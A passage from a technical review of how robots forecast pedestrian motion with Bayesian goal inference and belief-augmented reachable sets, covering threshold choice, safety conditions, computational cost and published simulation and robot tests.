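Faster computation also allows shorter time steps in the forecast, which Lu and colleagues see as an advantage because the planner can respond to finer changes. At low β, shorter steps also reduce how far the forecast spreads. Their experiments used half-second steps, so a random walker moving at 1 metre per second would typically be 1.2 metres away after three seconds. With steps of a tenth of a second, that distance would be 0.55 metres.

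### People who react to the robot

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for. Fisac and colleagues also leave such responses out of their model. They argue that a person who tries to avoid the robot only makes a collision less likely, so the robot may benefit from people's cooperation without relying on it.

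The simplification does affect β, though. A person who steps aside for the robot leaves the direct route to the goal, and the robot may infer that its model is failing. Bajcsy describes a similar case in a demonstration with two people and two quadcopters. The model also left out how people move around each other. When the two people did this, the forecasts widened and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass.

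Waiting is often acceptable for a small quadcopter, but a car that never expects other drivers to make room may be unable to merge into traffic. Bajcsy describes a safety monitor, developed by Tian and colleagues for such situations, that takes control when a collision is close. A standard monitor protects against anything the other driver could do, as if the driver were trying to cause a crash. The new monitor uses a game-theoretic model, in which each driver has their own aims and considers how the other is likely to respond. It infers from the other driver's behaviour how strongly the robot car influences them, and stops guarding against actions that are very improbable under the model.

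In one simulated merge, the standard monitor made the robot car take unnecessary evasive action and abandon the merge, although the other driver was willing to cooperate. In another simulation, a version that used the game-theoretic model without checking whether it fitted the driver led to a collision that the full method avoided.

When the driver's behaviour doesn't fit the model, this monitor goes back to protecting against every action the driver could take. This avoids the problem of random steps that cancel out. But a robot that relies on cooperation may already have moved into a gap it expected the driver to leave open. If the driver doesn't yield, the robot has to notice this and get out of the way in the time that remains.

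## How can a predictor use the model only to exclude unlikely actions?

A robot that infers β becomes more cautious only after the person has done something improbable. Bansal and colleagues proposed a predictor that is cautious from the start. It uses the goal model to rule out actions the person is very unlikely to take next, and treats all the remaining actions alike. The forecast contains every position the person could reach through the remaining actions. It is wider than the Bayesian forecast, which weights each action by its probability, and narrower than the forward reachable set, which excludes no actions.

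The method repeats the same few steps over the forecast horizon:

1. Average the action model over the belief, to get one density for each heading.
2. Keep the headings whose density is at least the action threshold δ. These are the admissible actions.
3. For each admissible heading, work out where it would take the person and what the robot would believe after observing it.
4. Start again from each of these new pairs of position and belief.

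At the end, the robot discards the beliefs and avoids the positions.

### Which headings the threshold keeps

In symbols, the averaged density and the set of admissible actions are

P(u | x, b) = Σ b(g)·P(u | x, g)

U(x, b) = {u : P(u | x, b) ≥ δ}

In the running example, if δ is 0.2 per radian, which Bansal and colleagues describe as relatively high, and the belief is 50/50, all headings within about 78° of straight ahead are admissible. A step straight ahead has a density of 0.31, slightly more than the 0.29 for a step directly towards either goal, because straight ahead is one standard deviation from both goals, while a step towards one goal is two standard deviations from the other.

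If the belief in g₁ is 0.9, the admissible range shifts to between −21° and +103°. A step directly towards g₂ now has a density of only 0.11, so the threshold excludes it. Lowering δ to 0.1 brings it back:

| δ (per radian) | Admissible headings, belief 50/50 | Admissible headings, 0.9 on g₁ | Share of the model's probability kept at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −146° to +146° | −109° to +158° | 99% |
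| 0.1 | −107° to +107° | −50° to +123° | 91% |
| 0.2 | −78° to +78° | −21° to +103° | 77% |
| 0.3 | −35° to +35° | −1° to +86° | 37% |

The last column gives the chance that someone who behaves exactly as the model describes will take an admissible first step. At δ = 0.2, about a quarter of such people will take an inadmissible first step, and only about half will keep to admissible headings for three steps. The rest may still be inside the forecast, because a different series of admissible steps can lead to the same place. At δ = 0.3, the threshold excludes even a step straight towards a listed goal.

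A threshold on density can also exclude every action. At 50/50 no heading has a density above 0.308, so with δ = 0.35 no action would be admissible. The forecast would then be empty, and a planner that used it directly would treat the whole room as free.

The same danger arises if the robot also infers β, which Bajcsy leaves to future work. If a person walks at random, every heading has a density of 1/(2π), or about 0.159 per radian. If the robot's confidence fell to β = 0.05, the densities would all lie between 0.151 and 0.167. A threshold of δ = 0.2 would then exclude every heading, so the forecast would be empty just when the robot had learned that its model was useless. With δ = 0.15, every heading would be admissible and the forecast would widen to the full forward reachable set. This is safer than the random forecast, in which steps in different directions largely cancel out.

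### Why the belief has to be tracked

Ratner (2022), in *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, explains the problem with choosing the admissible headings once, from the current belief, and using them for the whole forecast. This would be simpler, but it would amount to letting the person draw a new goal from that same belief at every step, regardless of their earlier steps.

Suppose the belief starts at 50/50 and the person's first predicted step goes towards g₁. If the robot kept using the initial belief, a second step directly towards g₂ would still have a density of 0.29 and be admissible. After a Bayesian update, the belief in g₁ is 0.88 and the density of that second step is 0.12, so the threshold excludes it. Updating the belief inside the forecast makes later predicted actions consistent with earlier ones.

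If the robot is confident to begin with, reusing the belief has the opposite effect and makes the forecast too narrow. With 0.9 on g₁ and δ = 0.2, the lowest admissible heading would stay at −21° for the whole forecast, so the person could never walk straight towards g₂. With a tracked belief, they can do so on the third step:

| Step | Belief in g₁ before the step | Lowest admissible heading | Heading taken | Belief in g₁ after the step |
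|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −21° | −20° | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | −31° | −30° | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −79° | −45° | 0.12 |

Each step is likely enough to be kept under the belief at that moment, and each makes the next turn towards g₂ more plausible. Bajcsy describes this effect in simulations, where the forecast spread towards g₂ over time even when the belief strongly favoured g₁, because moving away from g₁ was still likely enough.

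The effect occurs only if δ is low enough. For a person going to g₁, a heading of 0° has a density of 0.308. If δ is below that, some admissible headings lie on g₂'s side of straight ahead even when the robot is almost certain of g₁, and each of them lowers the belief in g₁. If δ is above it and the robot is already confident of g₁, every admissible heading raises that belief further. Bansal and colleagues saw this in their plots for high thresholds, where the predicted positions and beliefs both moved towards the favoured goal.

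The forecast also depends on how often the robot updates its belief. In the table, the robot takes one reading per second, so the forecast excludes walking directly to g₂ for the first two seconds. At 200 readings per second, the same two updates would take 10 milliseconds, in which the person walks 1 centimetre, and the initial belief of 0.9 would have almost no influence on the forecast. Frequent readings therefore widen this forecast, whereas they make the Bayesian forecast too narrow. A forecast that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, but it discards much of what the robot has learned about the person's goal.

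### The joint state and its equation

To track the belief, the robot uses the joint state z of position and belief from the analysis of learning times. In the running example, z changes according to

dz/dt = f(z, u) = (v·cos u, v·sin u, γ·(b⁺ − b) + k(b))

where b⁺ is the belief after a Bayesian update on heading u, γ is the observation frequency, and k(b) describes changes of goal.

Real updates happen in jumps, but this equation changes the belief smoothly, so it only approximates the belief that the robot will hold. Bajcsy derives it by assuming that one reading arrives at a random moment in every interval of T seconds. In a short time dt, a reading arrives with probability dt/T and moves the belief to b⁺. Otherwise, only k(b) changes the belief. Averaging the two cases gives the equation, with γ = 1/T. If the belief starts at 50/50, T is 1 second, and the person walks straight towards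 g₁ for one second, the equation gives a belief of 0.78, while an ordinary Bayesian update gives 0.88.

The belief-augmented forward reachable set, or BA-FRS, contains every joint state that the person can bring about through admissible actions:

BA-FRS(τ) = {z(τ) : some u(·) with u(s) ∈ U(z(s)) at every moment s leads from z(0) to z(τ)}

The number of possible paths is infinite, so the robot can't check them one by one. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation computes the boundary of the set instead. It uses a function V(τ, z) that is zero or negative for joint states inside the set at time τ and positive outside. At the start, V equals a function l(z) that is negative only in a small ball around the current position and belief. From then on it satisfies

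∂V/∂τ + max over u in U(z) of ∇V(τ, z)·f(z, u) = 0

The gradient ∇V points out of the set, so its dot product with f(z, u) measures how fast heading u moves the boundary outwards. V falls at the maximum of this product over the admissible headings, which expands the region where V is zero or negative.

With δ = 0, the threshold excludes no headings, so the belief has no effect on where the person can go. The solution for position alone is then V = |x| − r₀ − v·τ, where r₀ is the radius of the initial ball. This describes a disc that grows at the person's walking speed, as the full forward reachable set should. Excluding some headings slows or stops the growth in those directions.

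The planner needs positions only, so the last step projects the joint states onto the floor:

K_δ(τ) = {x : (x, b) is in BA-FRS(τ) for some belief b}

The planner avoids K_δ(τ) instead of K(τ), the set it avoids when it uses a Bayesian forecast. K_δ(τ) doesn't show which of its positions are more probable, so a planner that has to accept some risk cannot use it to choose the smallest risk.

### The cost of tracking the belief

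Bansal and colleagues solve the equation numerically on a grid, and each goal after the first adds a dimension to the grid. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such methods have traditionally been impractical beyond five continuous state variables. For a person on a flat floor, that limit allows about four goals.

Bajcsy nevertheless reports that the BA-FRS has an advantage in computing time when people may change goals. Its computing time grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, while that of the Bayesian predictor in her comparison, which tracks every possible sequence of goals, grows exponentially. The Bayesian predictor became too slow for forecasts longer than 1.8 seconds.

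The robot can avoid this exponential growth, though, because in her model the next goal depends only on the current one. It can keep one probability for each pair of position and goal and update these probabilities at every step. The Bayesian predictor's computation time then also grows in proportion to the horizon. With a long list of goals, it would probably need less computation than the other predictor.

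### Why a person walking to g₃ stays in the forecast

When the person walks straight ahead to the unlisted goal g₃, the Bayesian forecast gives the corridor in front of them a probability of only 0.3% after nine steps. The BA-FRS forecast still includes the point nine metres ahead. The first step straight ahead has a density of 0.31, above the threshold of 0.2, and it leaves the belief at 50/50, so each of the next eight steps has the same density.

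The BA-FRS never multiplies the probabilities of successive actions. A long series of moderately likely steps can have a tiny probability as a whole, but the forecast still includes it if each step passes the threshold. The forecast also includes someone who holds the same heading throughout, so shortening the time step doesn't make the predicted steps cancel out the way it does in the random forecast.

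A wrong belief does less harm here too. Straight ahead is equally far from the directions of g₁ and g₂, so its density is 0.31 whatever the robot believes. For the person who has walked ten steps at +10°, the robot's belief in g₁ is 0.988 and the Bayesian forecast concentrates around +45°, but another step at +10° has a density of 0.37, so it remains admissible.

The method protects these two people because their headings are close enough to the direction of a listed goal. If someone turns around and walks away from both goals, their heading has a density of 0.0056 under a 50/50 belief, which is below every threshold in the table. Watching that person for longer doesn't help, because their steps leave the belief unchanged and each new forecast excludes the next step.

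If the listed goals are close, the forecast can exclude even a person who walks straight ahead. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are 10 metres from the starting point, still at ±45°. After the person has walked 3.2 metres straight ahead, each goal lies 61° from that direction, and beyond that point the density of another step straight ahead is below 0.2. A five-second forecast made at the start therefore leaves out the point 5 metres in front of the person, since only an unbroken straight walk could reach it in that time. Lowering δ to 0.1 would keep straight ahead admissible for 6 metres.

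### When the forecast is sure to contain the person

Bansal and colleagues state a condition under which the forecast is safe. Write P*(u | x) for the density of the person's real actions, whether or not their goal is on the list. The condition is that, for every action u,

P*(u | x) ≥ δ implies P(u | x, b) ≥ δ

Every action that is at least δ-likely for the real person must also be at least δ-likely under the robot's belief. The paper states, without giving a proof, that the forecast then contains every position the person can reach through actions that are at least δ-likely for them.

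The argument starts from the person's real position and the robot's current belief. If the person takes an action that is δ-likely for them, the condition makes it admissible, so the resulting pair of position and belief belongs to the BA-FRS. If the condition also holds for that new pair, the next δ-likely action is admissible too, and so on to the end of the horizon. Dropping the beliefs from these pairs leaves the person's positions, which all lie in K_δ.

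The second step of this argument needs the condition to hold at the new pair, but the paper states it only for the current belief, which isn't enough. Suppose the person is going to g₃ with 45° of heading noise, so headings within 61° of straight ahead have a density of at least 0.2. At a 50/50 belief, the admissible headings extend to 78° on either side, and the condition holds. The person then steps at +60°, which raises the belief in g₁ to 0.94 and the lowest admissible heading to about −19°. To get back on course, they step at −60°. This heading has a density of 0.21 for someone going to g₃ but only 0.06 under the robot's belief, so the threshold excludes it.

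After these two steps, the person is exactly 1 metre in front of the starting point. With steps of 1 metre, the only way to get there in two seconds is to move at +60° and −60°, in either order, and the threshold excludes both orders. The forecast for that moment therefore omits the person's position, although the condition held at the start and both actions were likely enough for the person. In the continuous version, a rapid zigzag could reach the same point, so the forecast would include it. The example with goals 10 metres away fails in both versions, because the condition holds at first but stops holding as the person moves.

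The condition must therefore hold for every combination of position and belief that the person's likely actions can produce. Hu and colleagues state a similar requirement for a related method. An autonomous car is unsure whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and each type has a known set of possible actions. The car does not guard against a type while its belief in that type is below a threshold. Their safety result requires that, at every time step, the person's next action belongs to a type whose belief is at or above the threshold.

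In 1,000 simulated trials with a threshold of 0.2, the car had no failures as long as the requirement held. When the person could also take actions of types with a belief as low as 0.05, the car failed in 3.3% of trials. A policy that guarded against both types throughout had no failures in either case, but took about 6.3 seconds to finish instead of 4.8. In a larger simulation with an adversarial human, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the human could violate the requirement. The safety result didn't strictly apply in that simulation, because the car's policy was an approximate solution found by reinforcement learning.

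A designer can't check the condition directly without knowing how the person really behaves. For a goal on the list, however, the averaging gives a simple bound:

P(u | x, b) ≥ b(g)·P(u | x, g)

Any action with a density of at least δ/b(g) under the person's goal g is therefore admissible. With δ = 0.2 and a belief of 0.5 in the true goal, this threshold is 0.4, so all headings within 31° of the goal are admissible. With a belief of 0.1, the threshold rises to 2. The action model's density never exceeds 0.51, so the bound no longer guarantees that any action is admissible.

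A guarantee for the whole forecast requires a lower limit on the belief in each listed goal, which a model of changing goals provides. If the switching probability is 0.05 per step and the robot mixes its beliefs before applying the threshold, neither belief can fall below 0.05. With δ = 0.02, every heading within 31° of a listed goal then stays admissible throughout the forecast. The guarantee doesn't cover a person walking in another direction to an unlisted goal, and the low threshold makes the forecast include most of the room.

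### How much of the model the method still uses

Bansal and colleagues write that their method uses action probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. This is true of each step once the belief is given. The forecast treats an action with a density of 0.21 the same as one with a density of 0.5, because both count as admissible. But the belief comes from Bayes' rule, which uses the exact densities, both for the observations before the forecast and for the updates within it.

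It would be tempting to conclude that the robot only needs to rank the headings correctly for each goal. Suppose a designer assumes 32° of heading noise instead of 45°. For each goal the ranking is the same as before, since headings closer to the goal are always more likely. But the densities change, and so do the averages and the updates:

| Assumed heading noise | Density straight ahead, belief 50/50 | Density towards g₁, belief 50/50 | Belief in g₁ after one step towards it |
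|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 32° | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.98 |

With 45° of noise, straight ahead is the most likely heading, but with 32° it is less likely than a step towards either goal. At δ = 0.3, the 45° model keeps straight ahead and excludes the direct steps to the goals, while the 32° model does the reverse. The ranking of actions under each goal therefore doesn't determine their ranking after averaging over the goals.

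The errors described earlier still affect the forecast, but less strongly. If the robot counts one decision many times, it starts the forecast with an exaggerated belief. The admissible headings then shift towards the favoured goal but don't narrow to a small range around it. At δ = 0.2, the range is −21° to +103° for a belief of 0.9 in g₁ and −16° to +106° when the robot is practically certain, so extra confidence beyond 0.9 changes little. In the Bayesian forecast, however, raising the belief from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the positions around g₂ a hundred times less probable, which may put them below the planner's limit.

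The claim is most accurate for a single step and a low threshold. With δ = 0.02, if a designer gets the densities wrong by a factor of two, the edges of the admissible range at 50/50 move by less than 20°. With δ = 0.2, the same error could leave no admissible headings.

### Including the robot's own response

The BA-FRS forecasts only the person's motion, and the planner has to avoid all of it, even if the robot could step aside later, once it has seen more. Hu and colleagues apply the restriction on the person's actions to a different calculation, which also covers the robot's choices. They look for the joint states from which the robot can reach its destination safely, whichever of the allowed actions the person takes. The belief is again part of the state, so the calculation includes what the robot will learn on the way. In one simulated crossing, the car's left turn forced the other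 party to reveal that they were a pedestrian, and the car then passed safely in front.

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) combines this calculation with a threshold on density. A robot arm and a person reach for objects on the same table. A learned predictor gives several possible movements of the person's arm, given the robot's plan. For each sufficiently probable movement, the robot keeps the trajectories with a density of at least δ and guards against every action between the smallest and largest values they contain. This range includes any unlikely actions that lie between likely ones, so the restriction is more cautious than a plain threshold.

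In 1,000 simulated trials, the arm took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object, while a version that guarded against all human actions took 2.6 seconds. The arm collided in 1.9% of trials and the more guarded version in 1.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The simulated person followed a fixed rule of choosing a different type of object from the robot's, and the predictor had learned from data generated by the same rule.

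## How well does excluding unlikely actions work?

In the published tests, when people depart from the model, the BA-FRS contains them more often than the Bayesian forecast does, but it also covers about twice as much of the floor. The tests are small, and their action model has 45° of heading noise, the most favourable value for a person walking midway between two goals. With 15° of noise, the same method can leave that person out of the forecast.

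### The test with a goal in the middle

Bansal and colleagues simulated a person walking straight to an unlisted goal midway between two listed ones, and a robot that initially gave each listed goal a 50% probability. The robot collided with the person when it planned around the Bayesian forecast. It went around the person when it used the BA-FRS with the same kind of planner.

They then repeated the comparison with a person and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot. According to Ratner, who worked with Bansal and Bajcsy on the method, the robot's destination was behind the person's starting point, so the two had to pass each other. The robot planned six seconds ahead and could drive at up to 0.6 metres per second, about the speed assumed for the person. It collided with the person when it used the Bayesian forecast, but turned early and passed safely when it used the BA-FRS. The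 full forward reachable set forced it off the test area, because a person walking at that speed for six seconds could end up anywhere in a disc 7.2 metres across.

The TurtleBot demonstration shows that the method runs on a real robot and that the simulated collision can happen in the real world. It does not measure how often either forecast fails. Neither account gives the number of runs or the distances between robot and person, and the designers chose a layout in which they expected the Bayesian forecast to do badly. A motion-capture system supplied nearly exact positions, which a robot in a hotel lobby would not have.

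The Bayesian forecast was also a weak baseline. In one of Ratner's comparisons, the forecast covers two seconds in 18 steps. If those steps have independent headings, the forecast is far too narrow, as in the corridor example, and straight ahead is more than four standard deviations from the direction of either goal. In that case, the test shows that the BA-FRS can outperform a Bayesian forecast with independent headings, but one with persistent headings might also have avoided the collision.

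### Forty-nine simulated walks

Ratner also reports three series of simulations, each with a different fault in the robot's model. In all three, the model had two goals and 45° of heading noise, and the BA-FRS used δ = 0.02.

| What the model gets wrong | What the simulated person does | Walks |
|---|---|---|
| Heading noise | Walks to g₁ with one of five noise levels, from none to completely random | 35 |
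| Goal | Walks straight to one of seven unlisted goals | 7 |
| Obstacles | Walks to g₂ around one of seven obstacles missing from the robot's map | 7 |

The measures are the accuracy and conservatism described earlier. A forecast counts as accurate at a given moment only if it contains the person's true position at every step up to the horizon.

| Forecast | Share of the full set covered, first series | Accuracy |
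|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | about 22% | drops as the person departs further from the model |
| BA-FRS | about 45% | high at all five noise levels, and higher than the Bayesian forecast's for unlisted goals and obstacles |
| Full forward reachable set | 100% | 100% |

Ratner reports the 45% directly. The 22% is implied by Ratner's description of the BA-FRS as about twice as conservative as the Bayesian forecast. In the separate example, an unmodelled obstacle made the belief swing to the wrong goal. The Bayesian forecast shifted with it, but the person's whole path stayed inside the BA-FRS.

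Some of the gain in accuracy must come from size alone, because a forecast that covers twice the area will contain the person more often even if the extra area is poorly chosen. A fairer comparison would lower the Bayesian forecast's state threshold, ε, until both forecasts covered the same area. In one comparison, Ratner set ε so that the Bayesian forecast kept the 98% most likely positions. That percentage corresponds to δ = 0.02, but the two forecasts still covered different areas.

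The random walkers are also an easier test than they sound, because random steps largely cancel out. At 0.6 metres per second, a person who takes 18 random steps in two seconds typically ends up about 30 centimetres from the starting point, so a forecast can contain them by covering the floor nearby. Someone who walks steadily away from both goals is a harder case, and the series with unlisted goals has only seven walks that might include this case.

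None of these three series used a robot, so they measure forecasts rather than collisions. Ratner leaves it to future work to test with several people and to study how comfortable people feel near the robot.

### When the action model is too narrow

The forecast includes the person walking to g₃ because the action model gives their heading a fairly high density, and that density depends on the heading noise the designer assumed. For a heading that misses a goal by an angle d, the density is largest when the heading noise σ equals d. A smaller σ puts too little probability so far from the goal, while a larger one spreads the probability over all headings. The person walking straight ahead misses both goals by 45°, so the 45° of noise in the published test gives their heading the highest density it can have. The table shows what happens with other values:

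| Assumed heading noise | Density straight ahead (per radian) | Kept at δ = 0.2? | At δ = 0.1? | At δ = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.22 | yes | yes | yes |
| 45° | 0.31 | yes | yes | yes |
| 30° | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| 20° | 0.09 | no | no | yes |
| 15° | 0.017 | no | no | no |
| 10° | 0.0001 | no | no | no |

Suppose the designer assumes 15° of noise and sets δ = 0.1. At a 50/50 belief, the admissible headings form two separate ranges, from 15° to 75° on either side of straight ahead. A predicted first step at +15° raises the belief in g₁ to 0.997, after which the lowest admissible heading is +10°. Every later step raises that belief further, so the predicted person can never turn back towards the middle. After nine steps, the real person is 9 metres straight ahead, and the nearest predicted position is 1.6 metres to one side. The planner treats the gap between the predicted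 positions as free space, although it is more than 3 metres wide and the person is in its centre.

The continuous equation that Bansal and colleagues solve would partly hide this error. It lets the predicted person alternate very rapidly between +15° and −15°, which keeps the belief at 50/50 and moves them straight ahead at 97% of walking speed. After nine seconds, the forecast reaches 8.7 metres, only 30 centimetres short of the real person, so a planner that keeps a reasonable distance from predicted positions would avoid the real person too.

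A small sideways movement can defeat this protection. With 15° of noise, a single observed step at +7°, which takes the person 12 centimetres to the side over one metre, raises the robot's belief in g₁ to 0.94. At δ = 0.1, the threshold then excludes every heading near the direction of g₂. The remaining headings all count as evidence for g₁, so the continuous forecast also turns away from the person and doesn't come back. At ten readings per second, ordinary sway can have the same effect, because it takes a sideways drift of only just over a centimetre between readings.

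People crossing an open floor probably walk more directly than a model with 45° of noise assumes, so a designer who fitted σ to recordings of people walking to listed goals would tend to choose a smaller value. That would make the action model more accurate for those people but the forecast less safe for anyone walking to an unlisted goal. The designer could instead use two noise levels, a realistic one for updating the belief and a broader one for deciding which headings to exclude. If the broader one were 45°, straight ahead would keep its density of 0.31 whatever the robot believed. Ratner's simulations use 45° for both, so they don't test this.

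### Choosing the threshold

Because δ is a density, its value depends on the units. A threshold of 0.2 per radian is 0.0035 per degree. A program that measured headings in degrees but kept δ at 0.2 would exclude every heading, since no density in the running example exceeds 0.009 per degree. The same happens if the program replaces the continuous range with a list of headings and applies δ to the probability of each. With 36 headings, 10° apart, straight ahead has a probability of 0.054 at a 50/50 belief. Doubling the number of headings would halve that probability without any change in the person's behaviour.

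This may explain why the forecast in Ratner's results covers only 45% of the full forward reachable set. If δ = 0.02 is a density per radian and the goals are far away, even a robot that is certain of g₁ would include every heading within 114° of the direction of g₁. Its forecast would cover about 76% of the full set, and an uncertain robot's would cover more. If δ was instead the probability of one heading from a list spaced 10° apart, it would correspond to a density of about 0.115 per radian, and the forecast would cover roughly a third to two thirds of the full set. Nearby goals could also reduce the share, so this is only a plausible explanation. But using 0.02 with a different set of headings could produce a very different forecast.

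Bansal and colleagues describe the effect of the threshold δ in general terms. When δ is low, the forecast depends little on the prior. Raising δ brings the forecast closer to the Bayesian one, because it excludes series of moderately likely actions that lead to improbable places. If δ is too high, the forecast becomes overly optimistic. A designer can use this description to decide whether to raise or lower δ, but not to choose a specific value.

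Nakamura and Bansal avoid the problem of units by keeping a fixed central share of the probability for each control. The resulting range is the same whether the program measures angles in degrees or radians, and it can never be empty.

Keeping a chosen share of the probability doesn't by itself fix a narrow action model. In the running example with 15° of noise, a robot that adds headings from most to least likely would have to keep 99.7% of the probability before it included straight ahead. Nakamura and Bansal's version would do better at a 50/50 belief if the predictor summarised both goals in one Gaussian. The mean would then lie straight ahead, so any range around it would include the person's heading. But once the belief favoured g₁, the mean would move towards g₁, and a narrow range around it would exclude the person's heading.

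Nakamura and Bansal compared four values for the share, from 0.05 to 0.125, and used 0.075 because it produced forecasts similar in size to those the predictor's developers had obtained by random sampling. This choice matches the forecast to the predictor, but it doesn't establish how often real drivers leave the forecast. Nakamura and Bansal also warn that a large share can make the car overly cautious.

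### The cost of more goals

The number of points in the BA-FRS grid grows exponentially with the number of goals, because each extra goal adds a dimension. With 50 points along each dimension, two goals need 125,000 points and four need about 312 million. Eight goals, which is not many for a building, would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ points, far more than any robot could store.

A designer can avoid the extra dimensions by accepting a wider forecast. A heading's averaged density can't exceed its density under the most favourable goal, so every admissible heading has a density of at least δ under at least one goal, whatever the belief. If the robot allows all headings that pass this simpler test, its forecast contains the whole BA-FRS and needs only the two position dimensions, however many goals are on the list. In the running example with δ = 0.2, it would allow every heading within 106° of straight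 ahead, compared with 78° at a 50/50 belief. But observing the person would no longer narrow the forecast, and in a room with listed goals on all sides the test would exclude nothing.

Nakamura and Bansal keep more of the predictor's information by replacing the grid with a neural network, which they train with DeepReach to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation directly. Their problem has 14 dimensions, while they put the usual limit for grid methods at six. Most of the extra dimensions describe the limits on the other driver's controls at the start and end of the three-second forecast, with linear interpolation in between. They train the network in advance. While driving, the car enters the current limits and checks for a collision in 0.0037 seconds on average.

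The number of dimensions no longer depends on the number of goals, because the predictor reduces all its information to those limits. However, the forecast doesn't track the belief, so a predicted driver's later actions may be inconsistent with their earlier ones. The network has also learned only an approximation of the set, and only for limits within the range used in training. An error at the set's boundary could mark an unsafe position as free.

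They also criticise earlier methods, including the 2019 one, for relying on a small bank of reachable sets computed in advance. Some of what affects a forecast, such as the road layout, becomes known only while the robot is operating, and they argue that this makes a fixed bank too conservative. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes another approach and learns reachable sets online.

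Neural networks can also handle larger problems while keeping the belief in the state. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses a neural network as a safety filter, a component that overrides the robot's intended action when that action would be unsafe. Its example is an 18-dimensional encounter between a car and a pedestrian. The paper reports better safety and performance than with neural filters that consider only the physical state.

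In training, the simulated pedestrian learned to deceive the car by keeping the car's belief close to uniform. The paper gives this as a reason to seek formal guarantees. In the running example, the person walking to g₃ has the same effect on the robot's belief without trying to deceive it. The filter assigns a known set of admissible actions to each type of person it considers, so any guarantee based on those sets would still depend on whether they include what the person actually does.

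In all the BA-FRS tests, the robot knows exactly where the person is. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), which cites the 2019 method as related work, addresses a related problem by adding the covariance of the state estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, to the reachability calculation. The method for predicting people could need something similar, because it infers headings from small differences between positions. If each position is off by 5 centimetres sideways, the inferred heading is typically wrong by about 4° when the readings are a metre apart, but by about 35° when they are 10 centimetres apart. With 15° of assumed heading noise, a 7° error is enough to turn the forecast away from the person walking to g₃.

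## Can the robot widen its list of goals?

The BA-FRS limits the harm a missing goal can do, but it does not add that goal to the list. A designer can also make omissions rarer by covering the whole room with goals, adding a hypothesis that the person is going somewhere unlisted, or letting the robot propose new goals while it watches. Each method can protect the person walking to g₃, but the more prior probability it moves away from the listed goals, the wider the early forecast becomes for everyone else.

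### Goals everywhere

In *Bayesian intention inference for trajectory prediction with an unknown goal destination*, Best and Fitch (2015) estimate a moving agent's destination and its future path among fixed obstacles. Their method keeps several hypotheses about the destination at once, and they demonstrated it on recorded pedestrian motion.

If nobody has listed the destinations, the robot can lay a grid over the floor and treat every cell as a possible goal. The Bayesian update and the forecast work as before, with more terms in each sum. In the running example only the direction of a goal matters, so the grid becomes a ring. Suppose it has 36 goals, 10° apart, each with a prior of 1/36. The table compares the ring with the original two goals, for forecasts nine steps ahead:

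| Steps observed | Walking to g₁: probability of staying within 30° of that direction, two goals | Same, ring | Walking to g₃: probability of the ±5° corridor, two goals | Same, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 17% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 84% | 47% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 9 | 95% | 84% | 0.3% | 19% |

With the ring, a 1% collision limit keeps the robot out of the corridor throughout, so the person walking to g₃ is safe. But the robot must observe nine steps to forecast the path to g₁ as confidently as it could after one step with two goals. Before the first observation, the limit rules out every direction, as the full forward reachable set would. Even after the person has walked nine steps straight ahead, it rules out everything within about 50° of their path.

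Identifying a single goal takes far longer when the candidates form a ring. The person would have to walk 117 steps directly towards one goal on the ring before the robot's belief in it reached 0.9, compared with two steps when g₁ and g₂ are the only candidates. The delay hardly affects the forecast, because neighbouring goals lead to nearly the same positions, but it does affect a contingency planner that waits for a belief of 0.9 in one goal. Such a planner should add up its beliefs in all the goals that require the same response.

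The goals also have to be close enough together. Suppose they are 40° apart and the person walks midway between two of them. With one independent heading per second, the forecast for nine seconds ahead gives the ±5° corridor a probability of about 11%. With ten per second, each goal's forecast is much narrower and the corridor's probability is only 0.08%, so the forecast again leaves a gap between the goals.

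### The 2025 method for unknown goals

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) uses a long list of candidate goals and allows the goal to change. In its main simulations, most of the 45 candidates lie along the edge of a map, and several are in the middle. Goals on the edge cover people who are passing through, because any straight walk across a room ends at its edge, but goals in the middle are needed for people who stop there.

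The action model is the noisily rational one, with distances measured along the shortest path around known obstacles and an intention parameter, α, in place of β. At each observation, the robot

1. mixes its beliefs to allow for a change of goal,
2. computes the probability of the observed step for each goal, averaged over a separate distribution of α for that goal,
3. updates the beliefs and the distributions of α by Bayes' rule,
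4. simulates several hundred future paths, divided among the goals in proportion to the beliefs, and counts how many pass through each cell of the map.

The published formula for the probability of keeping the same goal, 1 − 1/(0.0025N) for N candidates, must contain an error, because it gives a negative value for N = 45. If the intended formula was 1 − 0.0025N, the robot's model gives the goal an 11% chance of changing at every step.

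Yin and colleagues compared four versions of the method on 500 simulated paths. The target chose a new goal every 30 to 100 steps, with a new value of α each time.

| Version | Average belief in the true goal | How often the most probable cell was right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 | 33% |
| Fixed goal, inferred α | 0.16 | 34% |
| Changing goal, fixed α | 0.31 | 55% |
| Changing goal, inferred α | 0.34 | 61% |

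Most of the improvement comes from letting the goal change. Inferring α helps a little, but only when the goal can also change. Every true goal in this simulation came from the list of candidates, so the results don't show what happens when the true goal isn't on the list.

A second test, on recorded pedestrians, comes closer to that question because real people choose their own destinations. The new method's average error over 4.8 seconds was between 0.34 and 0.46 metres in five scenes. Three learned predictors had errors of 0.54 to 1.47 metres when Yin and colleagues averaged over 20 forecasts, although one of them had errors of 0.13 to 0.35 metres when scored on its best forecast out of 20. The averaged comparison may favour the new method, because the paper suggests using the mean of the simulated paths as the forecast for such scores, and a mean of many paths usually has a smaller error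 than a single random path.

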